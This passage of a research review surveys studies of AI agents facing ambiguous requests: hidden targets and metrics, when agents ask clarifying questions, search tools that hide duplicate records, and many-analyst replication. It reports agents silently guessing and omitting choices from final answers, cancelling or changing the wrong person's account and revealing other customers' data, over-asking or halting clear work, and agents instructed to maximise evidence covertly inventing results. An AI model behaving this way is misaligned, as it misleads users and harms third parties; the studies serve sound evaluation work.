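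The false target, or decoy, has to look as plausible as the real one. To build it, the researchers combined the columns least related to the true target into a score for each row. They gave the row with the lowest score the true target's lowest value, the row with the next-lowest score the next-lowest value, and so on. Suppose three hours had 10, 200 and 50 rentals, and scores of 0.4, −1.2 and 0.9. The second hour has the lowest score, so it gets 10, and the decoy column reads 50, 10, 200. It contains the same numbers as the real column, but in different rows. Finally, the researchers added noise so that a standard model would predict the decoy about as well as the real target. The model's performance on the two targets was within 0.02 in 29 tasks, but differed by more than 0.10 in seven.

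Ambig-DS tested six ways of picking out the true target, some using leading language models, to check that nothing gave the answer away. These methods were right between 49% and 63% of the time, and none was reliably better than chance.

### Hiding the metric

For the metric tasks, Stoisser and colleagues changed only the instructions. In one task, the agent must predict which aerial photos contain a cactus. The original instructions specify the metric ROC-AUC, the chance that a random photo with a cactus gets a higher score than a random photo without one. The ambiguous version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". It still specifies what to predict, but not whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

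The choice matters even if the model is excellent. Suppose it gives two cactus photos probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two other photos 0.3 and 0.1. Each cactus photo outranks both of the others, so the ROC-AUC is 1. If the agent rounds these to 1, 0, 0 and 0, the second cactus photo ties with both of the others. Ties count as half, so the score becomes

(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.75

Claude Haiku 4.5 made this mistake on a task that involved predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed. It submitted zeros and ones, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340. When it could ask about the metric, it scored 0.609.

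### What the agents did

Five agents attempted every task in three conditions: with the full instructions, with the ambiguous version, and with the ambiguous version plus one question. Before writing the question, which could be up to 50 words long, the agent could look through the data but not train a model. Claude Haiku 4.6, which had the answer, replied truthfully to only what the agent had asked. In the second condition, agents weren't invited to ask questions, but they could state their assumption in their final answer.

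The scores below run from 0 to 1 and appear in the order full, ambiguous, one question.

| Agent | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, one question | Scores, target tasks | Scores, metric tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63, 0.44, 0.61 | 0.31, 0.22, 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49, 0.39, 0.45 | 0.11, 0.05, 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56, 0.32, 0.52 | 0.27, 0.23, 0.26 |
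| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64, 0.49, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.23, 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61, 0.32, 0.52 | 0.26, 0.22, 0.26 |

On the target tasks, being allowed to ask one question recovered 89% of the lost performance for Gemini 3 Flash, 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 69% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for GPT-5.4 Nano. GPT-5.4 asked a question on 94% of the tasks but still used the wrong target on 24%, so it must sometimes have asked about something else or misused the answer.

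The agents chose the wrong target on 39% to 63% of tasks, but with two matched columns an agent can do little better than guess. Always picking val_1 would be wrong on 20 of the 51 tasks, or 39%, the same as the best agent's result. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than random guessing between the two columns, possibly because there are more than two ways to answer. On the bike task, for example, Gemini 3 Flash treated the two columns as casual and registered riders, which the original data also listed, and predicted their sum. Its score dropped from 0.937 to 0.692.

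More importantly, the agents almost never told users they were guessing. The paper's introduction states that no agent flagged the ambiguity in any task, but a later audit of the target tasks found that 4% of GPT-5.4's final answers presented the choice as one the user could change. None of the other agents' answers did. Yet the agents had often noticed the ambiguity. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted it in its reasoning or code in 64% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42% and GPT-5.4 in 30%. Better detection alone wouldn't have helped the user in those runs, because the agent had already detected the gap and left it out of its answer.

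Three-quarters of Gemini 3 Flash's final answers did name the target it had used, but without inviting the user to change it. A manager who knows her own table might catch a mistake that way. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no hint of an assumption in 88% of its final answers.

On the metric tasks, the agents rarely noticed that the metric was missing. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned it in passing in 9% of runs, and the other four never did in their reasoning. The agents built a model for the wrong metric in 5% to 18% of runs, and in another 8% to 49% they submitted no real model, only something like a column of identical values. Stoisser and colleagues count both as silent failures. The second kind probably has little to do with the hidden metric, since for four of the five agents it was about as common after a question as before. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 33% both times.

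### How realistic is a perfect tie?

Real tables rarely contain two equally good targets. Columns have meaningful names, somebody may have written documentation, and last year's report shows what the company predicted then. An agent that uses such clues should be right much more than half the time, so we can't infer from the error rates in Ambig-DS how often agents choose the wrong target in real work. Stoisser and colleagues likewise describe their tests as a diagnosis of how agents fail, not an estimate of how often they do.

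Ambig-DS defends its artificial setting mainly on the grounds of control. Each ambiguous task has a complete twin with the same scoring, so the researchers can trace a drop in performance to the hidden detail. The control is imperfect on the target tasks, because the ambiguous tables also lose their meaningful column names, which may explain part of the gap that remained after a question. A tie also makes it easier to judge an agent that stays silent. When clues remain, the agent may have made a well-founded guess, and it would be wrong to blame it for not interrupting the user. A tie leaves no clues to support a guess, so the agent should always say something.

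This makes the tie a good test of disclosure, and if anything an easy one, because two columns with identical sets of values are hard to miss. An agent that doesn't report them seems unlikely to point out that "lose" could mean two things. But nobody was there to reply in the ambiguous condition, and an agent might disclose more to a real user. The objection applies less to the metric tasks, because people do forget to say how they'll judge a result. Real projects also leave several such choices open at once, often with no single correct answer, as happens when many AI analysts study the same dataset.

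### Needless questions and silent choices

One remedy is to let agents ask, and Stoisser and colleagues found that how often they did so depended heavily on the wording of the permission. The permissive instructions told the agent that it could ask one question or write "NONE". The strict ones added that it should ask only if the task and data couldn't settle the matter, and that needless questions carried a penalty. The researchers tried both on the ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask, and on the clear originals, where it shouldn't. The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent asked.

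| Hidden detail | Agent | Permissive, ambiguous | Permissive, clear | Strict, ambiguous | Strict, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 88% | 96% | 2% |
| Target | GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% | 98% | 51% | 8% |
| Target | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 2% |
| Target | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0% |
| Target | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 65% | 33% | 4% |
| Metric | Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 95% | 16% | 5% |
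| Metric | GPT-5.4 Nano | 79% | 87% | 0% | 5% |
| Metric | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Metric | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| Metric | GPT-5.4 | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With permissive instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question every time. On tasks where the target was clear, 88% of its questions were about style. With strict instructions, GPT-5.4 never asked about a hidden metric and silently chose one.

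Stoisser and colleagues combine the two rates into one score, where A is the share of ambiguous tasks with a question and F is the share of clear ones:

score = 2 × A × (1 − F) ÷ (A + 1 − F)

An agent scores 0 if it always asks or never asks. Ambig-DS concludes that no agent was well calibrated on both kinds of task, but this slightly understates how well Gemini 3.1 Pro did. With strict instructions, it scored 0.97 on targets and 0.82 on metrics, and asked no needless questions.

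Strict instructions suppressed questions about metrics much more than questions about targets. The agent can see two similar columns in the data, whereas "a standard evaluation procedure" reads like a complete instruction. LHAW's vague wording may have misled its agent in the same way.

The software around the model, called the harness, also affects how often agents ask for information. In *AM-Bench*, this rate varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9 points). Newer models still have both problems. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all models and tasks, 53% of the 609 questions were about a requirement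 the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested only how well agents ask clarifying questions, which is a different skill from knowing when to ask. They made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". Two experts rated a sample of these almost as natural as real questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum (4.12 against 4.25 out of 5). Every task was ambiguous and the instructions encouraged all eleven agents to seek clarification, so the test can't detect needless questions.

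GPT5-Coder uncovered 95% of the missing requirements in an average of 1.5 turns, while Qwen2.5-Coder uncovered 64% in an average of 2.4. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to GPT5-Coder putting several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the type of data, wait for a reply, and then ask about the sort order. The LHAW study, however, counted bundled questions as a fault. The better approach presumably depends on whether the user prefers to read one long message or reply twice.

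*Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that translate plain-language requests into database queries, and found that they often stopped asking questions while ambiguities remained. Instructing them to ask a fixed number of questions, from two to ten, recovered a good deal of performance, with diminishing returns as the number rose.

### Asking only when the answer matters

A quota applies equally to every request. A more selective agent would drop any question whose answer wouldn't change the result. Wu's definition of an assumption includes the same test.

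*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs code to check whether the answer to a question would change a program's output. For example, a request to "output the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. CONTRA has a language model list possible questions about the request, with two plausible answers to each. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it, which guards against a bug in one of them. With A = 2 and B = 3, the first group returns 25 and the second returns 7, so CONTRA keeps the question. It then asks the questions it has kept one at a time, up to five, and skips any that an earlier reply has made unnecessary.

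CONTRA was tested on *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has 419 programming tasks from which annotators deleted one to three details, and on 80 complete tasks. Averaged over four models, 45% of CONTRA's questions matched a deleted detail that the agent hadn't yet asked about, and CONTRA found 38% of the deleted details. When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, 42% of their questions matched and they found 19% of the details. In a separate comparison using a smaller model, CONTRA and the coding agent Claude Code each asked questions on 5% of the complete tasks, but CONTRA found 21% of the deleted details and Claude Code found 6%.

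CONTRA therefore found about twice as many gaps without becoming more of a nuisance, but the finished programs improved much less. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% of programs passed all tests, up from 56.1% when the model filled in the missing details itself. With GPT-5.5, the share rose from 62.5% to 64.6%. CONTRA still missed more than half of the deleted details, and an agent can implement an answer incorrectly even after receiving it.

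Fang and colleagues also turned CONTRA into an add-on for Claude Code that reviews the agent's work afterwards. In their demonstration, a developer asks for support for Brotli, a compression format. The agent enables every format that an underlying library can handle and doesn't explain this choice in its closing message. The add-on reports the choice, along with four other decisions, and supplies a test that shows how the alternative would behave. Over 40 small tasks, the add-on listed 262 decisions, of which 116 were missing from the agent's own account. In the demonstration, its report appeared about 130 seconds after the request, and the add-on raised the cost from $0.47 to $0.70.

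Running six programs per question only works for code. A method that takes less computation is to have the agent rate how incomplete the request is. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report two scores at every step: their confidence in the next action, and the uncertainty of the request, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). The agent must ask for clarification if the request's uncertainty reaches 0.5. A single confidence score isn't enough to decide when to ask, because low confidence can come from a hard task or a vague request, and only a vague request calls for a question.

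Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail. He scored them with F1, calculated the same way as Ask-F1. Compared with a single confidence score, the separate rating raised the average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks and from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks. The models varied widely. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked a question for about 83% of the incomplete requests, and GPT-5.1 for about 11%. The threshold also has the same trade-off as the strict instructions. When Matsnev raised it to 0.75, the share of incomplete household requests for which GPT-5.1 asked a question fell from about 48% to 4%.

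The extra rating may also distract the agent from its task. Average success across all the tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, a drop small enough to be chance, but GPT-5.1's success on simulated websites fell from 32% to 19%. In the failed runs that Matsnev inspected, the agent often reasoned at length about whether the request was complete, then gave little thought to the action.

Training could avoid this by building the judgement into the model. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions about software faults for a separate coding agent. Its reward is the average of four scores: whether the questions avoid asking for what the fault report already contains, whether they are specific to the fault, whether the user could answer them, and whether they concern the kinds of information that most affect success, with error messages counting the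 most.

On 250 incomplete reports, the coding agent fixed 22.4% of the faults without questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's questions, which averaged 3.0 per report. With GPT-5's questions, which averaged 5.1 per report, it fixed 35.6%. With the complete reports, it fixed 41.6%. When the researchers dropped the part of CLARITI's reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4%, close to the rate without questions. Every report in the test was incomplete, so the results don't show whether CLARITI would ask no questions when a report is clear.

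Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train on the value of the question itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but couldn't affect the choice, whereas asking when they need to arrive could settle it. During training, CLEAT runs the task several times from the same point in the conversation, sometimes asking a particular question first and sometimes letting the agent carry on as it likes. The value of the question is the difference in average results:

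g = Q − V

Here Q is the average result after asking and V is the average result without that prompt. A second, smaller model learns to predict g, and the agent asks only if the prediction is above zero. Huang and colleagues keep measuring g throughout training because the gain from asking grows as the agent gets better at using answers and shrinks as it gets better at guessing.

With a small open model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings. It beat the strongest alternative by 13.2 percentage points on travel planning and 6.5 on judging whether a request was incomplete. The method needs tasks that researchers can replay from the same point with a known goal, which rules out training on live conversations with a sales manager. It also accounts for the user's time only on benchmarks that penalize questions. On other benchmarks, the agent asks whenever it predicts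 any gain, however small, which amounts to setting c, the penalty for asking a question, to zero.

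## Acting on the wrong record: what a search result hides

An agent can only ask about a choice it has detected. When the sales manager's agent opens Okoro's record and finds two email addresses, it can ask the manager which to use. If the database returned only the first address on file, the agent would send the offer there with no sign that another existed, so it couldn't ask about the choice or report it.

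Zhao, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026). In their main example, a user asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", and the records contain two reservations under that name. A user who types this might mean either one, so the agent makes an assumption when it chooses between them. This happens during execution, when the search result comes back.

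### What a request takes for granted

The word "the" in the request signals an unstated assumption that there is exactly one such reservation. Philosophers and linguists call this a presupposition. Their standard example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), is "The King of France is bald". Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that such a sentence is false because it asserts, among other things, that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence presupposes a king without asserting one, so if there is no king, it is neither true nor false. A presupposition usually remains when the sentence is turned into a question or a denial, so "Don't cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva" also presupposes a single reservation.

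People usually accept a presupposition even when it is new to them. If a colleague mentions that all of Fred's children are asleep, most listeners accept that Fred has children. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this accommodation and said that the missing presupposition comes into existence "provided that nobody objects". Zhao and colleagues apply the idea to agents. An agent that receives the request accommodates the presupposition that exactly one reservation fits, and a search result with two reservations counts as an objection.

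Lewis also noticed that "the dog" can refer to one of several dogs if that dog is the most salient, as in "The dog got in a fight with another dog". This explains why a partial search result is so misleading. If the search returns only one of two reservations, that one becomes the most salient to the agent, while the user, who never sees the result, may mean the other.

Agents also accept assumptions too readily when their tool results leave nothing out. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked for another audiobook. All four agents acted on a supposed preference that the user had never confirmed, without checking it first.

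### The look-or-ask rule

Zhao and colleagues propose a rule for when an agent may act. Let u be the instruction and Π(u) the set of claims it rests on, such as "exactly one reservation fits". Treat each claim φ as the set of situations in which it is true, and let σ be the set of situations that agree with everything the agent has read so far. The agent may take the action if, for every φ in Π(u),

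σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D

The three options are:

1. The agent has seen that the claim holds (σ ⊆ φ), because the claim is true in every situation that is still possible.
2. The agent asked the user about the claim (Q), and the user settled it in favour of the action or authorised the action anyway (V).
3. The agent told the user about the claim while the action could still be undone (D).

If a search lists every match and returns one reservation, only situations with one reservation remain in σ, so the agent may cancel it. If the search returns one reservation and a count of two, the claim that there is only one reservation is false in every remaining situation, and the agent has to ask or disclose. If the search returns only the first match, σ contains situations with one reservation and situations with two, so the claim is open. The agent then has to ask or disclose even when there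 is only one reservation.

The look-or-ask rule is stricter than comparing the expected loss with the time a question takes. Suppose one request in 500 matches two people and the agent picks the wrong one half the time, so p is 0.001. If a wrong cancellation takes ten hours to repair, the expected loss is 0.001 × 600 minutes, or 36 seconds. If a question would take the user a minute, the comparison favors going ahead without asking. The look-or-ask rule doesn't allow this, however rare such double matches are.

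The strict rule is similar to one in American agency law, under which human agents ordinarily lack authority to act when they should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations. The rule is easy to defend when the agent can run a complete search, because searching doesn't burden the user and the agent rarely knows p anyway. It is much harder to defend when the only search tool returns a single match, because the agent would have to question all 500 users to protect one.

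### Why a more careful agent can't solve this alone

Let α₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking its first question when one record matches, and α₂ the same probability when two match. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything the agent is allowed to read looks the same in both cases, then

α₁ = α₂

The proof considers the agent's moves in order. The agent starts with the same instructions in both cases, so each possible first move has the same probability in both. If that move is a search, the possible results also have the same probabilities in both cases, and so do the possible second moves. The same reasoning applies to each later move until the agent acts or asks. If the two cases look slightly different, α₁ and α₂ can differ by at most ε, the largest gap between the two cases in the probability of any set of histories.

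The same argument applies to anything that makes the agent more cautious, such as an extra instruction or a program that reviews its actions. If an agent cancels 98% of the time whether one reservation matches or two, an instruction that lowers the rate to 10% when two match also lowers it to 10% when only one does. The agent can avoid every wrong cancellation by always asking, but it can't ask only when two reservations match unless a tool helps it tell the two cases apart.

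### Listed, counted and missing records

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates, each with a small set of records, a search tool, a tool for opening a record, and one action that the agent couldn't undo. The agent's standing instructions described only its role, such as travel assistant. They tested 36 earlier agents and, on selected conditions, three of the newest models available in October 2026. Each agent attempted every template five times in each condition it ran.

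The table shows the share of runs in which agents acted without asking. A high figure is good in the first row, where only one record matches. In the other rows two records match, so every action breaks the look-or-ask rule.

| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| First of two matches | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
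| First match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| First match, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| First match and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier agents acted in 54% of runs when the search result showed one record and included the second only in a count, and in 20% when it listed both, although they could infer from either result that two records matched. Most could also report the count correctly. When asked how many records matched, Qwen3 Coder Next answered "two" 99% of the time, but it still acted in 95% of runs with the count, compared with 18% when it saw both records. Some models mentioned the count in their reasoning and then cancelled the reservation they were shown.

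An agent that sees a count can open the second record with one more search. The earlier agents opened it in 855 of 2,880 runs and then acted in 8% of those runs, compared with 74% of the runs in which they didn't open it. This comparison can't prove that opening the record prevents the mistake, because careful agents may be more likely both to check and to hold back. A test of gpt-oss-120b at different levels of reasoning effort is more informative because the model stayed the same. At the lowest effort, it opened the second record in 8% of runs and acted in 95%. At the highest, it opened the record in 95% and acted in 3%. It still acted in 96% of runs when only one record matched.

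The three newest models opened the counted record every time and never acted. After reading both reservations, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the user the route, date and fare of each and asked which one to cancel. But when the search returned only the first match, these models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Blaming them would be unfair, because the tool's description was like that of the tool that lists every match, so an agent that trusted it had good reason to think there was only one reservation.

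Adding a note that other records might match made the newest models ask for clarification, even when only one record matched. With the note, they acted on 4% to 13% of requests that matched a single record, almost the same rate as when two matched. The proof implies this result, because the note is identical in both cases. Showing the agent a count of matching records leads to far fewer unnecessary questions, because the agent can go ahead when the count is one.

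Listing both records doesn't always help either. In one variant, the user first asked the agent to cancel another passenger's reservation and then added the request about Sophia Silva. Even though the agents could see both records matching her name, 29 of the 36 earlier agents still acted on the second request in at least a third of runs. When agents acted on it, they acted on both records 87% of the time, which would have cancelled a second flight that the user wanted to keep or that belonged to a stranger.

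### When the user says the folder is empty

Zhao and colleagues also tested requests in which the user states a claim outright, such as "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." The search result either counts the folder's contents or lists them. Of the 31 earlier agents that attempted these tasks, 27 acted reliably when the claim was true. When the folder contained one item, these 27 acted in 28% of runs if the result gave a count and 29% if it gave a list, so the count worked just as well here.

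Including the sentence "It is empty" made agents more careful, apparently because it gave them a claim to check against the record. Without it, the same agents acted in 67% of runs when the count was one. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since people do delete folders with files in them.

The opposite happened when the researchers added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" to the original request, while the search still counted two. The 18 agents that acted reliably on a single match acted in 78% of runs, up from 65%. With the added sentence, GLM-4.7 opened the second record in 5% of runs, down from 79%, and acted in 95%, up from 9%.

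Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check a claim about the record they are about to change, but take the user's word about any other record unless they can see it. This fits the averages, but the two sets of tasks also differ in wording and subject. Deleting a folder that the user wrongly thinks is empty is certainly a mistake, while cancelling one of two reservations has a fair chance of being right. The researchers had planned to test whether a count would be much weaker than a listing for folders too. It wasn't, so their explanation still needs its own test.

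### When the action can be undone

Under the third part of the rule, an agent may guess if it tells the user in time to reverse the action. This would spare users many questions, so the researchers repeated some of the tasks with 13 earlier agents, using a reversible action. They stated in the tool's description that the action could be undone at any time, and gave each agent a second tool for restoring the record.

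Agents that had held back from the permanent action now acted more often, in some conditions by as much as 44 percentage points. In return they were supposed to tell the user about a second match, but they seldom did. Of the 12 agents that acted when the search counted a second match, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs, even though any mention of another match in the final message counted. Fang and colleagues found that Claude Code, a coding agent, also leaves choices out of its closing messages.

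An undo tool only helps a user who knows that something went wrong. If the agent cancels the wrong Sophia Silva's flight and reports "Done", she may not find out until she gets to the airport. Some agents mentioned the other reservation, but only after cancelling. When the cancellation was permanent, Qwen3.5-27B did this in 63% of the runs in which it acted on a count. The researchers didn't test reversible actions with the newest models, which may disclose more.

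### Two customers with the same name

The small record sets in these tasks are artificial, so Zhao and colleagues also altered tau-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a simulated user. A tool in its retail section looks up customers by name and zip code and returns only the first match. No two of the benchmark's 500 customers share both, so the original tasks could not expose the problem. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to each of 87 tasks, and 13 earlier agents attempted every task.

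They compared four versions of the search tool. In the runs below, the simulated user could give a street address if asked. The third column counts conversations in which the agent revealed data from the other customer's profile or orders to the user.

| Search tool | Changed the wrong account | Showed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, no second customer | – | – | 66.0% |
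| First match, other customer stored first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| First match, other customer stored second | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When the original tool returned the other customer, agents usually read that profile, assumed it was the user's and continued. In about a quarter of conversations they changed the wrong account, for example by cancelling an order, mostly without questioning whose account it was. Claude Opus 5.5 made such changes in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 40. Neither model acted on a counted second record.

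Returning every match prevented most of these changes, but agents then read both profiles to tell the customers apart and often revealed one customer's details to the other. Partly hiding the addresses mostly stopped this, but a smaller leak remained. Agents read out options such as "7** Park Avenue" and "2** Elm Street" to find out which customer they were talking to, which revealed the other customer's street in 64% of the conversations where this was possible.

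The street check avoids both problems. When several customers match, the tool returns an error that a street address is required. The agent asks the user for one, and the tool returns an account only if the street matches. A truthful user who knows their street can't end up in someone else's account, so those zeros follow from the design. The experiment showed that the extra step didn't reduce task completion, since the 66.5% is within a point of the result with no second customer.

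Anyone who knows a customer's street can pass the street check, so a real shop would need proper authentication as well. The researchers didn't test the check with users who lie or forget, or try the simpler remedy of returning every match and instructing the agent to ask for the street.

A question helps only if the answer can show which of the two customers is the right one. The two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. In ten of those cases, the user's reply fitted both customers. In the other four, the agent had described the account as verified, and the user told it to continue.

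### Changing the tool or the instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Zhao and colleagues tried adding an instruction not to choose for the user when several records fit or when a record contradicts something the user said. When the search result gave a count of two, the instruction cut the share of runs in which the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. But it also made agents stop when nothing was wrong. On requests with a single listed match, the average rate of action across the 36 agents fell from 80% to about 45%.

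Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests, and ten of them match two records. The instruction prevents about 4.5 guesses (10 × 45%), of which perhaps half would have hit the wrong person. It also stops the agent from carrying out about 350 of the 990 clear requests (990 × 35%). That is around 150 needless interruptions for each wrong cancellation avoided, which few companies would accept.

The instruction's effect varied greatly between agents, though. With it, gpt-oss-120b acted on every clear request and never on a counted pair, while Qwen3.5-122B stopped acting on clear requests. The researchers class the instruction as a selective check for seven of the 36 agents and a blanket brake for 16. A developer would have to test it on the particular model and test it again after an update.

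Wording can't help much when the search returns only the first match. In tau-bench, when the other customer was stored first, agents changed the wrong account without questioning it in 211 of 1,131 conversations. The cautionary instruction reduced this to 189, and a tool that returned every match reduced it to 19. For the two newest models, a stricter policy combined with a note that other customers might match prevented every wrong change, but only by stopping them from making any changes. On tasks with just one matching customer, the two models completed 2 of 80, down from 67.

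Software that checks each action before it runs has the same weakness. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested agents that always picked the right tool but used it on the wrong person, file or account in 24% to 26% of runs. They added a gate that gathers the plausible candidates for each name and blocks the action until one of them is clearly right. This eliminated the wrong targets, although agents completed fewer tasks because they stopped to ask. But the gate can only consider the candidates it finds, so if the search returns only one Sophia Silva, the gate will let the cancellation through even if she is the wrong one.

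The evidence therefore favours repairing the search tool first, which is often easy. Zhao and colleagues had a language model examine the code of 418 search tools from agent software and benchmarks. Among the tools from agent software that limit their results, 85 (40%) gave no sign when they had left records out. For 73 of those 85, the underlying service did report that more records existed, but the tool's developer had dropped that information, and restoring it would take a line or two of code.

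The survey also suggests that the Sophia Silva case is rarer than the experiments might imply. Of the 85 tools, 79 return at least ten records, so two matching reservations would both appear, and only four of all 418 clearly return just the first match. The researchers chose the tools by hand, so these counts can't show how common the problem is in companies' own systems. A limit of ten can also leave out the right customer if eleven people are called John Smith.

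Repairing the tool doesn't make the model irrelevant. Llama 4 Maverick acted in 98% of runs with both records in front of it.

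## Many AI analysts, one dataset

Even when an agent's tools hide nothing, its user sees one result and can't tell how much it would have changed if the agent had filled in the missing details differently. Running the agent several times can show this. If the sales manager's agent ranks customers by revenue in six runs and by number of orders in four, her request left that choice open, even if the agent didn't mention it in any run.

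Social scientists first ran many-analysts studies with human teams. The teams work independently on the same data and hypothesis, and the organisers record each team's choices and compare the conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. (A result is significant if its p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme when there is no real effect, is 0.05 or less.) The teams could disagree without any of them making a mistake, because an analyst has to decide which players to leave out, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, and each decision has several reasonable options.

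Such studies take dozens of teams months or years, so researchers rarely run them. AI agents can repeat an analysis in minutes. Researchers can also change only one thing about an agent, such as the model or a sentence in its instructions, which they can't do with people.

### Nearly 5,000 analyses

Bertran and colleagues gave agents three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and US election surveys going back to 1948. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the chance of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players. The agents therefore didn't have to work out what to predict, which is the ambiguity Ambig-DS tests. Each agent decided everything else, including how to clean the data, how to treat missing values and which model to use, and then reported whether the data supported the hypothesis.

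The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, and were given one of five personas through their instructions. The first persona was neutral, the second suspected that the hypothesis was false, and the third was already convinced that it was true. The fourth had to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The fifth had the same task, but was also told that maximising this evidence was the main goal and not to mention this in the report.

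In pilot runs, some agents had invented results or repeated published findings from memory. Bertran and colleagues therefore had a separate auditor, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run. The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. It rejected 23% of the neutral runs and 57% of those with the most aggressive instructions.

Even the runs that passed the audit disagreed. On the election data, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of control variables and whether the agent pooled survey years. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most aggressive persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. The audit narrowed this gap but did not close it. Results also depended on the model, especially on the soccer and programming data.

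Repeated runs can also test whether written instructions are complete. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the details missing from the written method made little difference.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reproduce 72 figures from a published study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents matched every figure except one misprint. With the methods and results but no code, Codex matched 39% of the figures exactly and Claude Code less than 1%. The researchers traced most of the errors they inspected to four choices that appear in neither the article nor its supplement, such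 as how to treat an income code of 999,996, which means "no answer". These choices mattered less for the conclusions, since the agents got the direction and significance right for more than 91% of the figures.

### When one choice explains nearly everything

A user who sees a wide spread of results can tell that some choice was left open, but not which one. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, measured how much each choice contributed to the spread. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, about seven billion rows, and asked for the yearly trend in six quantities. An earlier study had put similar questions to 164 human teams and used about 27 years of working time.

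The variance of the estimates, which measures how widely they spread, has two parts:

Var(estimate) = variance between choices + average variance within a choice

Suppose the sales manager asks six agents how fast sales are growing. Three measure revenue and report 5%, 6% and 7% a year. The other three count orders and report −5%, −4% and −3%. The group averages are 6% and −4%, and the overall average is 1%.

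Between choices: ((6 − 1)² + (−4 − 1)²) ÷ 2 = 25

Within each choice: (1² + 0² + 1²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67

Total: 25 + 0.67 = 25.67

The choice between revenue and orders accounts for 97% of the variance (25 ÷ 25.67), so asking the manager which one to use would remove almost all of the disagreement.
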